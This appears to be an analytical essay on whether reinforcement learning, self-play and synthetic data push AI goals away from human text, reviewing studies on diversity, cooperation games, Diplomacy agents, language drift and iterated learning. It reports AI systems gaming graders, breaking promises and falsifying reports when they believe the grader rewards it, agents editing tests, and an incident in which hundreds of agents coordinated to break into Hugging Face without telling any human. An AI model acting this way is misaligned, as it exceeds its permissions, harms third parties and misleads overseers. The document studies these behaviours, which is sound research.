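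RL can make a model less likely to solve a problem in many attempts by reducing the variety of its answers. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model will solve only one. Korbak and colleagues' analysis would lead us to expect this loss of variety from training on reward alone.

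Karan and Du (2025) reached a similar conclusion without any RL, using a sampling algorithm to bring a base model's performance close to that of its RL-trained version. Both studies used open models that are now old. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the methods of the time and suggest that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities.

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, did train for longer and reached the opposite conclusion, that RL can discover "genuinely new solution pathways". They reported that their RL-trained models beat the base models even on tasks where the base models failed regardless of the number of attempts, though their graphs stop at 256 attempts.

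Byrnes is not convinced, though he admits that he only skimmed the paper. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice means never. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already take, though the result would look like a completely new ability.

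RL can produce this result even though the full sequence never succeeds at first, because training can start by reinforcing success on shorter versions of the problem.

For a question about goals, the change in how often such an ability appears matters a lot, and I would put less weight on whether it counts as new.

RL has made the 20-step behavior common, even though a developer could test the base model a million times without seeing it. If the behavior were an elaborate deception, the human precedent for each step would be little reassurance.

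Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tests whether RL can teach a model to combine what it remembers with what it reads in the prompt. When the model had already learned these two skills separately, the RL-trained version still outperformed the starting model at 512 attempts, so the starting model apparently could not combine them by luck. When the model had not learned the skills well enough, the starting model matched the RL-trained version within 32 attempts.

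*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a related result for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and arrange the operations in ways they had not seen in training, but they still struggled with some of the more lopsided arrangements. However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) still describes RL's role in this kind of transfer as "less understood".

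RL can apparently build things that a pretrained model would almost never produce, but it needs parts the model already has. Nobody has shown that goals work the same way. If they do, RL could combine human traits, such as exam technique and stubbornness, into a motive in proportions no person has.

### What readable reasoning shows

Byrnes finds further evidence of human influence in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. RLVR usually rewards only the answer, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. If RL had reshaped a model completely, he would expect its reasoning to look something like a string of unrelated word fragments from many languages. The reasoning of current models can be strange, but people can mostly read it, so he concludes that imitation still has far more influence than RL.

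This argument works better against a total transformation of the models than against a partial one. Models may reason in language because it is a good tool for long problems, especially since today's models carry much of their work forward by writing it down. One reader compared them to scientists, who have hunches they can't put into words but still keep notes in ordinary language. Byrnes replied that if a teenager spent years becoming an expert mathematician, her later notes would baffle her younger self, even the parts written in words. He thinks RL has changed language models much less than that, but he agrees that a model could acquire some new concepts while its reasoning stayed readable. A model might also acquire a new goal without needing any new concepts.

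The style of a model's reasoning is also a poor guide to how much RL has changed it. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, often wrote its reasoning in a style that people found hard to follow. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reports that Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who has seen o3's reasoning from several stages of training, thinks the most likely cause was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, rather than RL. The same commenter says that o3 scored better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a test of how useful a model's reasoning is for monitoring it, although Claude's reasoning was much easier to read.

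### Selfishness in cooperation games

Economic games show motives more directly. In a public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The organizer multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and taking a share of what the others gave, which economists call free-riding.

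In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. The researchers told the players the rules but gave them no goal. They counted a player as a free-rider if it contributed five tokens or fewer.

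None of the four ordinary chat models ever did so. Among the reasoning models, which get much more RL, the rate was 69% for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview. But o3-mini's rate was lower, at 7% on the low reasoning setting, zero on medium and 30% on high. People in the experiment on which the researchers based their game contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The o1 models gave much less, as did most of the chat models, which gave about 14 or 15.

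*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies in single-round games. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials. In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the public goods game, each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates.

| Non-reasoning / reasoning model | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
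|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 |

Another of Li and Shirado's experiments weakens these differences as evidence that RL makes models selfish. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials, but in only 33% when they prompted it to work through the decision in 15 steps. They did no further training, so reasoning at length was enough to cause most of the drop in cooperation. RL may matter mainly because it produces models that reason at length.

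The drop may not be a move away from human behavior either. Li and Shirado took their title from research on people, which found that those who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. Other researchers dispute what this shows about human intuition. Still, a model that gives less when it thinks harder could be imitating people who do the same, or it could be treating the game as an economics problem and giving the textbook answer.

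Neither study included base models, so it is uncertain how cooperative the models were before post-training. The chat models had also been post-trained, and cooperating 96 to 100 times out of 100 may reflect training to be agreeable more than anything in human text. The results for Claude and DeepSeek also suggest that a developer's other choices matter at least as much as whether the model reasons. Claude cooperated almost every time with extended thinking, while DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without it.

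### Reward-seeking during training

A better test follows a single model through RL, so that the human text stays the same and only the amount of RL changes. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research have done this with o3, using checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from a stage that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya, in a March 2026 post for OpenAI, studied metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee a task when the task doesn't mention this. It became more common during RL in o3 and in newer models, across safety tests, capability tests and games. They do not regard metagaming as harmful in itself. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a skeptical look at their transcripts, quotes their statement that successful reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) stayed very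 rare over the same period.

A model can also mention a grader without trying to satisfy it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore tested whether o3's actions depended on what it believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its actions depend on such beliefs. Acting in ways that happen to earn reward, as any successfully trained model does, is not enough.

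They first generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies followed the grader's preference, the checkpoint was reward-seeking. The documents included both preferences because a model trained only on the grader's might assume that everyone else shared it. They used documents instead of a prompt, which would have been simpler, because the model might have recognized a prompt as a test.

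Most of the preferences concerned trivial matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four checkpoints, the model sided with the grader more strongly as RL went on, whether the other party was OpenAI's leadership, users or European law. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. When two of those other parties conflicted, the results changed much less during training, so RL had done more than make the model more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

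The researchers then tested a moral choice. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later on. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

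RL did not introduce promise-breaking, since the early checkpoint broke promises even more often before the researchers trained it on any documents. The checkpoints differed in how much the model's honesty depended on the grader. Both had the same pretraining, so human text alone cannot explain this difference.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained with RLVR until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The training appears to have affected the two models very differently. On one style preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

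The o3 results call for caution because they come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also had trouble in a case where the researchers were supposed to know the answer. They had deliberately trained a model to please users, but it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They blame the way they trained it, and they may be right.

The checkpoints also do not represent the o3 that OpenAI released. In a discussion under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader noticed that the released model scored lower than the late checkpoint and suggested that safety training was the reason. However, OpenAI's researchers, quoted in the same discussion, said that reasoning about reward also rose when they gave more capabilities training to models that had already had safety training. The order of the two kinds of training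 may matter, although the researchers did not study this in depth.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

An incident in July 2026 shows similar motives outside a planned experiment. OpenAI had tens of thousands of AI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

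METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked at why the agents joined. Investigators used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. Agents could have several motives, but the main one was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

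The agents' beliefs about the scorer were also wrong. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a scorer would read their records to check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents spent days trying to fool a scorer they had only imagined. Their behavior depended on their beliefs about the scorer and not on the actual reward.

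Much of what the agents wrote sounds human. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped a plan to email a dataset's owner because that would be social engineering, even though the agents were using a hacked machine at the time. People who cheat at work often draw lines like this. Harry Law's comparison of a misbehaving model to a desperate professional cutting corners fits these agents quite well.

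The agents were also generous to each other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL simply makes models selfish. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing so that others could learn about the scorer. METR noticed no free-riding. However, this generosity need not come from human text. One researcher said that the agents had been trained to work with other agents, and METR did not investigate how training had produced any of the behavior.

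On the other reading, the reward produced the goal, and human text shaped only how the agents pursued it. The agents put an extraordinary amount of effort into the scorer, and their ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. Hardly any of them considered telling a human, and none tried to. A comment under *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes something similar in o3, which seems to have a "prior from capabilities training" about what to do. When this prior conflicts with good behavior, o3 often convinces itself that its developers wanted the bad action. If that description is right, o3 now has a prior that did not come from people, in addition to the one it learned from human text.

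Byrnes compares this behavior with that of Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in Bing in 2023, which he believes was a product of imitation without any RL. Sydney also behaved badly, but in what he considers a very human way, whereas newer models more often pursue a goal ruthlessly. The comparison is informal, and Sydney differs from the newer models in much more than RL.

The two readings are compatible to some extent. Human writing contains plenty of students who care only about the exam, so a model can draw on such a character before RL begins. The o3 checkpoints suggest that RL can then make that concern much stronger. This gives some support to the view that AI will have recognizable motives, but it weakens the case that those motives will be no stronger than they are in people, since few people would spend days breaking into another company's computers to learn how a test was marked.

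Byrnes expects more RL to worsen the obvious problems it already causes, since it has caused them while supplying only a small share of the information. He is probably right if the additional tasks also reward models for satisfying a flawed grader, but developers who could reliably catch cheating would not be rewarding it.

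## Self-play with and without a human starting point

With self-play, people no longer need to supply the problems a system learns from. For the human-text objection, though, the starting network matters more than the source of the problems. Some researchers start from a pretrained language model. Others start from random weights, so the network begins with no human habits. Researchers have used the phrase "zero data" for both, although it is a much weaker claim for a pretrained network, which has already learned from human text.

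### Puzzles from a pretrained model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model write programming puzzles and also solve them. Most of the puzzles consist of a program, an input and the output that the program produces, with either the input or the output missing. In others, the model sees a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the program. A typical round goes like this:

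1. The model reads six puzzles from earlier rounds and writes a new program and input that differ from them.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky modules or give different results when run twice.
3. The model tries to solve the puzzle, and Python checks the answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.
4. The model also earns a reward for writing the puzzle. This is zero if its attempts at solving the puzzle all fail or all succeed. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the success rate.
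5. Reinforcement learning (RL) updates the network for both roles.

The researchers estimated the success rate from eight attempts, so a puzzle earned the highest reward, 0.875, when the model solved it exactly once. As the model improves, it has to write harder puzzles to keep getting that reward.

"Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data" gave its model only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and says the model could have started without it. With self-play, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best competing model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6.

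"Zero data" means that no human wrote tasks or answers for the RL phase. The network had already learned Python, and roughly what a puzzle looks like, from human text. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for solving puzzles but not for writing them. Its average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method and 39.8 before any self-play. Most of the skill needed to write useful puzzles therefore seems to have come from pretraining. The base model also made a large difference. The same self-play loop added 13.2 points to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, but only 3.2 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

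That Llama model also produced a worrying line in its reasoning about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The line more likely came from human text than from the training loop, because the loop doesn't reward outsmarting anyone and the line sounds like something a film villain would say, but this is a single example.

Zhao and colleagues used no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, so it could have moved a long way. But because the rewards concerned only the puzzles, self-play probably leaves in place most of the prior over characters that the model learned from human text. The researchers tested the model's coding and mathematics but not its character.

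Agent0, a 2026 successor, lets the solver use tools. According to a summary in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), it rewards the question-writer for questions that leave the solver uncertain and lead it to use tools, and penalizes repetition. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct instead of checking answers with an interpreter.

Training on majority votes could strengthen the human-text prior. Suppose a pretrained model repeats a popular misconception in six attempts out of ten. The majority vote marks the misconception as correct, so training makes it more common, and the next vote is more lopsided. Checking the answer by running code in Python would have marked it wrong no matter how many people believed it.

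### Starting with random weights

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated a human Go champion in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. The following year, AlphaGo Zero learned without them. Its network began with random weights and estimated which moves were good and who would win. A search program used those estimates to look several moves ahead, which usually led to a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the search program's choices and the actual result of the game. AlphaGo Zero later won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion.

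AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, "from tabula rasa with no human data", as *SPADE* (2026) puts it. People supplied the rules, including what counts as a win, but nothing about how to play.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tried something similar with networks closer to language models. A generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a learner tries to predict the bytes those programs print. Both networks start with random weights. The researchers reward the generator for output that would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. They first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program could earn that reward by printing random bytes.

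The learner became steadily better at predicting English text, images and music, though it never trained on any of them. Cowsik and colleagues explain this by separating universal structure, such as copying and recursion, from contingent information, meaning the facts of a particular world. Self-play can generate universal structure, but a learner needs contact with the world to get contingent information, which includes English vocabulary and most human customs. A network trained this way might learn to handle nested clauses without learning that a promise binds the person who makes it.

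The experiments do use a KL penalty, but it keeps the generator close to a simple distribution that favors short programs, so it preserves nothing human. Some human influence remains, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate partly by testing the learner on web text. The experiments also used fewer than 25 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about what a large model trained this way would do.

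### Why chess programs can ignore human habits

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can benefit by changing strategy alone. A game of this kind may have many equilibria, but each player's expected result is the same in all of them. If the game is balanced, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

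In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against anybody, including a person who always picks rock. The player could win more by learning the opponent's habits, but doesn't need to know them to break even. So self-play can produce a strong player without any information about people.

This stops being true when players gain by coordinating. Suppose two players each choose between a human convention and an alternative. They get 1.0 each if both follow the human convention, 1.2 each if both follow the alternative, and nothing if their choices differ. Both conventions are stable, because a player who switches alone gets nothing.

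If self-play begins with copies that follow the human convention 95% of the time, following it earns 0.95 on average, while the alternative earns 0.05 × 1.2, or 0.06. Training therefore strengthens the human convention, even though the copies would all earn more if they all switched to the alternative. If the copies instead start at 50%, with the same rules and rewards, the human convention earns 0.50 and the alternative earns 0.60, so training moves them to the alternative. The tipping point is about 54.5%.

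### Diplomacy from scratch

The board game Diplomacy tests this well. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Players often need each other's support to make progress, and a support order only works if it exactly matches the move it supports. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

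*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play from random weights. One network proposes actions for a turn and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. A search finds an approximate equilibrium among the proposed actions, and training moves both networks towards the result. A turn can have more than 10^20 legal actions, so the program also tries small changes to good actions to look for better ones the first network missed.

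DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. However, an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it about 86% of the time. The guarantee against losing applies to an exact equilibrium, and DORA had only an approximate one.

In the seven-player game, however, seven copies of one agent always average a seventh of the points, about 14.3%, no matter how well they play. The researchers therefore put one agent among six copies of another. They used SearchBot and DipNet, two agents that had learned from human games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues had trained DipNet on more than 150,000 such games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). The researchers also trained an agent by self-play, starting from networks that imitated people. It is listed below as "human-started".

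| One agent | Six opponents | Average score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% |

Agents trained on human games did terribly among copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply a weak player. But among six copies of DipNet, DORA scored less than half of what SearchBot did. The agent with a human starting point did much better than DORA among human-like opponents, and almost as badly as SearchBot among copies of DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can settle into any of several incompatible styles of play, and that the starting point affects which one it reaches.

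The two runs of DORA differed only in their random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. DORA's style was therefore one of many that self-play without people can lead to, and human play is probably another.

### Diplomacy with a human anchor

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried to keep self-play compatible with people. They trained a network to imitate human players and used it as an anchor. During self-play, each agent planned by maximizing its expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the anchor. Developers use the same kind of penalty on language models, with β in place of λ.

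Their agent, Diplodocus, models players as following the anchor to different degrees by drawing each player's λ from a range of values. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, so it mostly tries to maximize its own score while predicting that the others will behave roughly like people.

They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The table also gives scores against a mixed group of AI agents, most of which relied on imitating people. DNVI used much the same self-play method as DORA but started from networks trained to imitate people. DNVI-NPU was a retrained version of the human-started agent from the earlier experiments.

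| Agent | Human influence on self-play | Score among AI agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting networks | 15% | Did not play |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting networks and fixed action proposals | 20% | Did not play |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor, stronger settings | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor, wider range of settings | 29% | 26% |

The two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in the ratings, while DORA came 32nd out of 43. With only 50 games per agent, the margins of error are large, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best people. DORA's 13% is close to an average score, but it is still a much worse result than in the two-player game, where DORA beat top players.

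Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and one thought DORA didn't allow for vindictiveness. When playing as Turkey, DORA kept expecting Russia not to attack, apparently because attacking wasn't Russia's best move. An agent that has only played copies of itself has no reason to expect spite, whereas base language models have learned about it from human text and predict retaliation quite well.

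DNVI is the most interesting case for the human-text objection. It started from human play but had no penalty for departing from it, and it became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, ending up only slightly ahead of DORA. Diplodocus-High, which had such a penalty throughout training, improved its score while still predicting human moves well. The penalty kept its play human, which a human starting point alone had not done for DNVI.

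This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a 95% start protected the human convention because agents did worse when their choices didn't match. Some human habits, though, are just weak play, and an agent can gain by dropping them even if everyone else keeps them.

Suppose the partner's behavior is fixed. Given that behavior, the human convention pays 1.0 and an alternative pays 1.2. The anchor gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The best trade-off between score and penalty then has

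odds of the human convention = (0.95 / 0.05) × exp((1.0 − 1.2) / λ)

The agent favors the human convention by about 16 to 1 when λ = 1, and the alternative by about 3 to 1 when λ = 0.05. The two tie when λ is near 0.068. In real self-play the partners are copies of the agent, so they change too, and dropping an old habit may hurt performance much less than it once did.

### When the convention is a language

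A language is also a convention, and Bakhtin and colleagues expect agents trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not end up using English. Agents that start with English can also move away from it during training, which researchers call language drift.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes an experiment with two pretrained translation agents that used English as an intermediate language. When the researchers fine-tuned both agents for reward, the English drifted "quite dramatically". Constraining the English with a language model still left word frequencies wrong. Linking the messages to images preserved them better.

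*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) gives examples from a system that was first trained to caption images and then to communicate successfully. Without a KL penalty, one caption began "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way. With the penalty, the caption was "mike is sitting on the tent", which is fluent but gets Mike's position wrong.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) extends this work to reasoning models. Sullivan and Koller prove that when RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores only the final answer, the written reasoning can drift arbitrarily far without lowering the expected reward. Supervised fine-tuning limits the drift because the model must imitate a fixed set of texts.

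These proofs concern what training allows, but Sullivan and Koller also ran experiments. They found more drift under RLVR than under fine-tuning when the base model lacked the ability the task required. One small model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, so its words were still English but no longer meant the same thing. Separate runs from the same model on the same problems developed different habits, much as the two runs of DORA did. Self-play could make this drift more common, because it keeps producing tasks at the edge of what the model can do.

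They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But drift doesn't necessarily make reasoning less readable, because their measure of it grows whenever a model becomes less likely to write something that people write, including mistakes. Suppose people give a certain wrong answer 10% of the time. If a model's chance of giving it falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the measured drift rises by about 0.7, even if the model's reasoning is in perfect English.

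Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model reasons as people do on a problem people get wrong, and still answers correctly, its words must have changed meaning. That may be true of very hard problems, but they don't show how much drift useful performance requires. They do note some practical evidence of a trade-off, which is that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, easier to read but hurt its performance.

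### From conventions to goals

Goals could depend on the starting point much as conventions do. In seven-player Diplomacy, the reward was compatible with several styles of play, and the starting networks or the anchor influenced which one the agents learned. The reward in language-model training is also compatible with many characters, and human text makes some of them much more likely than others.

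But every agent in these experiments had the same objective of scoring points, and human data changed how they pursued it. One of the experts called Diplodocus-High the most human-like agent and said it "seems to be very much in it for itself". Even a completely selfish agent has a reason to follow human conventions, because doing so is a good way to get support from people.

Conventions also have a source of stability that goals lack. A driver who switches to the other side of the road alone will soon crash, but an agent with a strange goal may face no penalty as long as it behaves as others expect. Its goal could therefore change during training while its conventions stayed human. Conversely, two agents could replace English with a faster code and still want exactly what they wanted before. Language drift is therefore weak evidence of goal drift, although it would make goal drift harder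 for people to notice.

Some human values are partly conventions. People keep promises because they think they should, and also because others stop trusting those who don't. Training with human-like partners would preserve the second reason. Training with copies would preserve it only if the copies kept punishing broken promises, which is more likely if they started from human text. The Hugging Face agents' generosity toward each other might be such a convention.

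Absolute Zero, like DNVI, has a human starting point and no anchor. But its puzzles involve no partner to cooperate with or betray, so human habits of dealing with others rarely affect the reward. Self-play on bargaining or negotiation would train against those habits more strongly, because a model could often earn more reward by dropping them.

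## Synthetic data across generations of models

Synthetic data affects the premise of the human-text objection more directly than self-play does, because it can replace the writing a model first learns from, while self-play gives the model new tasks to practice. Developers have a reason to use synthetic data, because the supply of good human writing hasn't kept up with demand. They also use some unintentionally. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that people put AI-written text online, where nobody can tell it from human writing, and it ends up in later training sets.

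How much human influence gets through depends on where the data came from:

| Data | Human influence that reaches the new model |
|---|---|
| Text written by a model that learned from human text | The facts, norms and characters of human writing, as the older model reproduces them, plus whatever post-training changed |
| Model-written text that passed a checker | The same, reweighted towards whatever the check favors |
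| Documents written to shape a model's character | The values of the people who gave the instructions, in an older model's words |
| Output of programs with no human content | People's choice of programs, and of tests to judge them by |

Text that passes a checker still contains the older model's habits, many of which came from people. But the checker can favor some characters over others, as a pass-or-fail reward can.

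Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested filtering training data for character. They had Claude respond to invented dilemmas in which it could reach a goal by unethical means, and an AI judge removed the responses in which Claude did so. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining responses reduced misbehavior on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then had Claude write responses with added instructions to think about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. With the best instructions, misbehavior fell to about 3%. Both sets of responses had passed the same check, so the larger improvement came from something the check didn't measure, probably the reasons Claude gave for its choices.

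### Where a chain of learners ends up

A model that learns from an older model's text and then writes text for a newer one is part of a chain. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where some chains of this kind end up. They were studying how languages change as people learn them from earlier learners, a process called iterated learning, but a hypothesis in their model can be anything a learner infers from data. Each step goes like this:

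1. A learner starts with a prior, P(h), over the possible hypotheses.
2. It sees data d from the previous learner and uses Bayes's rule to work out P(h|d), the posterior probability of each hypothesis given the data.
3. It picks one hypothesis at random, with chances equal to the posterior probabilities.
4. It produces new data from that hypothesis for the next learner, which has the same prior.

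Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain of learners grows, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability. Neither the first data in the chain nor the amount of data each learner sees affects this limit.

The main step of the proof shows that once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. Suppose the teacher's hypothesis already follows the prior. The teacher then produces data d with probability P(d), the sum over all hypotheses of P(d|h) × P(h). The next learner picks h with probability equal to the sum over all possible data of P(h|d) × P(d), which is P(h). Standard results about such chains show that the chain will reach the prior from any starting point, as long as learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and don't cycle between them in a fixed pattern. Intuitively, this happens because every learner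 applies the prior again, while the original data are used only once.

The prior in this proof is the learner's. A randomly initialized network has learned nothing from people, so its prior is only its inductive bias, meaning that its design and training method make some patterns easier to learn than others. If each network in a long chain started from random weights and learned only from the one before, the influence of the original human text would eventually disappear.

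Suppose there are two hypotheses, one human-like and one not, and the learners' prior for the human-like one is 0.2. Each hypothesis produces its own typical datum 90% of the time and the other's 10% of the time, and each learner sees a single datum. After a human-like datum, the posterior for the human-like hypothesis is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

After the other datum, the probability is about 0.03. If the first teacher is certainly human-like, the first learner will be human-like with probability 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.63. For the next four learners, the probabilities are 0.43, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.23. In each generation, the probability moves a little under half of the remaining distance to 0.2.

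If each learner has a 30% chance of seeing a new human datum instead of its teacher's, the probability settles near 0.40, twice the prior. It stays there only while new human data keep arriving.

Larger datasets slow the decline but don't change where it ends. If each learner sees five data points instead of one, the probability of being human-like is still 0.85 for the fifth learner and takes about 50 generations to fall to 0.30. Real training sets contain trillions of tokens, so a human trait that appears in a large share of documents might last through any realistic number of generations, while a trait that appears in few documents could fade much sooner.

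### How real training differs

The most important difference for the human-text objection is where each learner starts. Griffiths and Kalish count everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt as part of the prior, including what the learner knows from other data. If developers start each generation from the same model pretrained on human text, then the prior in the proof includes what that model learned from the text. The chain's convergence to the prior would then move it back towards human-like behavior instead of away from it.

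Real networks also don't sample hypotheses in the way the proof requires. Training usually ends with one set of weights that fits the data well, which is closer to picking the most likely hypothesis than to drawing one at random. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners pick the most likely hypothesis, the result depends on the data as well as the prior. In the one-datum example, each learner would adopt whichever hypothesis its datum suggested, and the human-like one would settle at 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the human-like hypothesis had a prior below 0.1, even a human-like datum wouldn't be enough for a learner to adopt it. The first learner would drop it, and no later learner would pick it up again. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) adds that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

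The proof assumes that every learner has the same prior and learns from a single teacher. In practice, successive models differ in size and design, and the web mixes the output of many models with human writing. Developers also discard bad data and retrain models that behave badly, so a drift that people notice may not last long. The result is therefore most useful as a warning about traits that nobody is checking, in chains of models that get little new human text after the start.

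### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues brought wide attention to a related problem called model collapse. When models train on their own output over several generations, rare cases disappear from the output, which becomes less varied and eventually degenerates.

A bell curve shows how this can happen. Suppose its mean and variance are estimated from 100 samples, 100 new samples are drawn from the estimated curve, and the process is repeated. With 100 samples, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1% too low on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is about 37% of the original. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts an analysis in which the curve eventually shrinks to a single point. Language can lose its rare cases similarly. If one document in a thousand expresses some opinion, a sample of a thousand documents has about a 37% chance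 of missing it, in which case later models in the chain have no examples of it to learn from.

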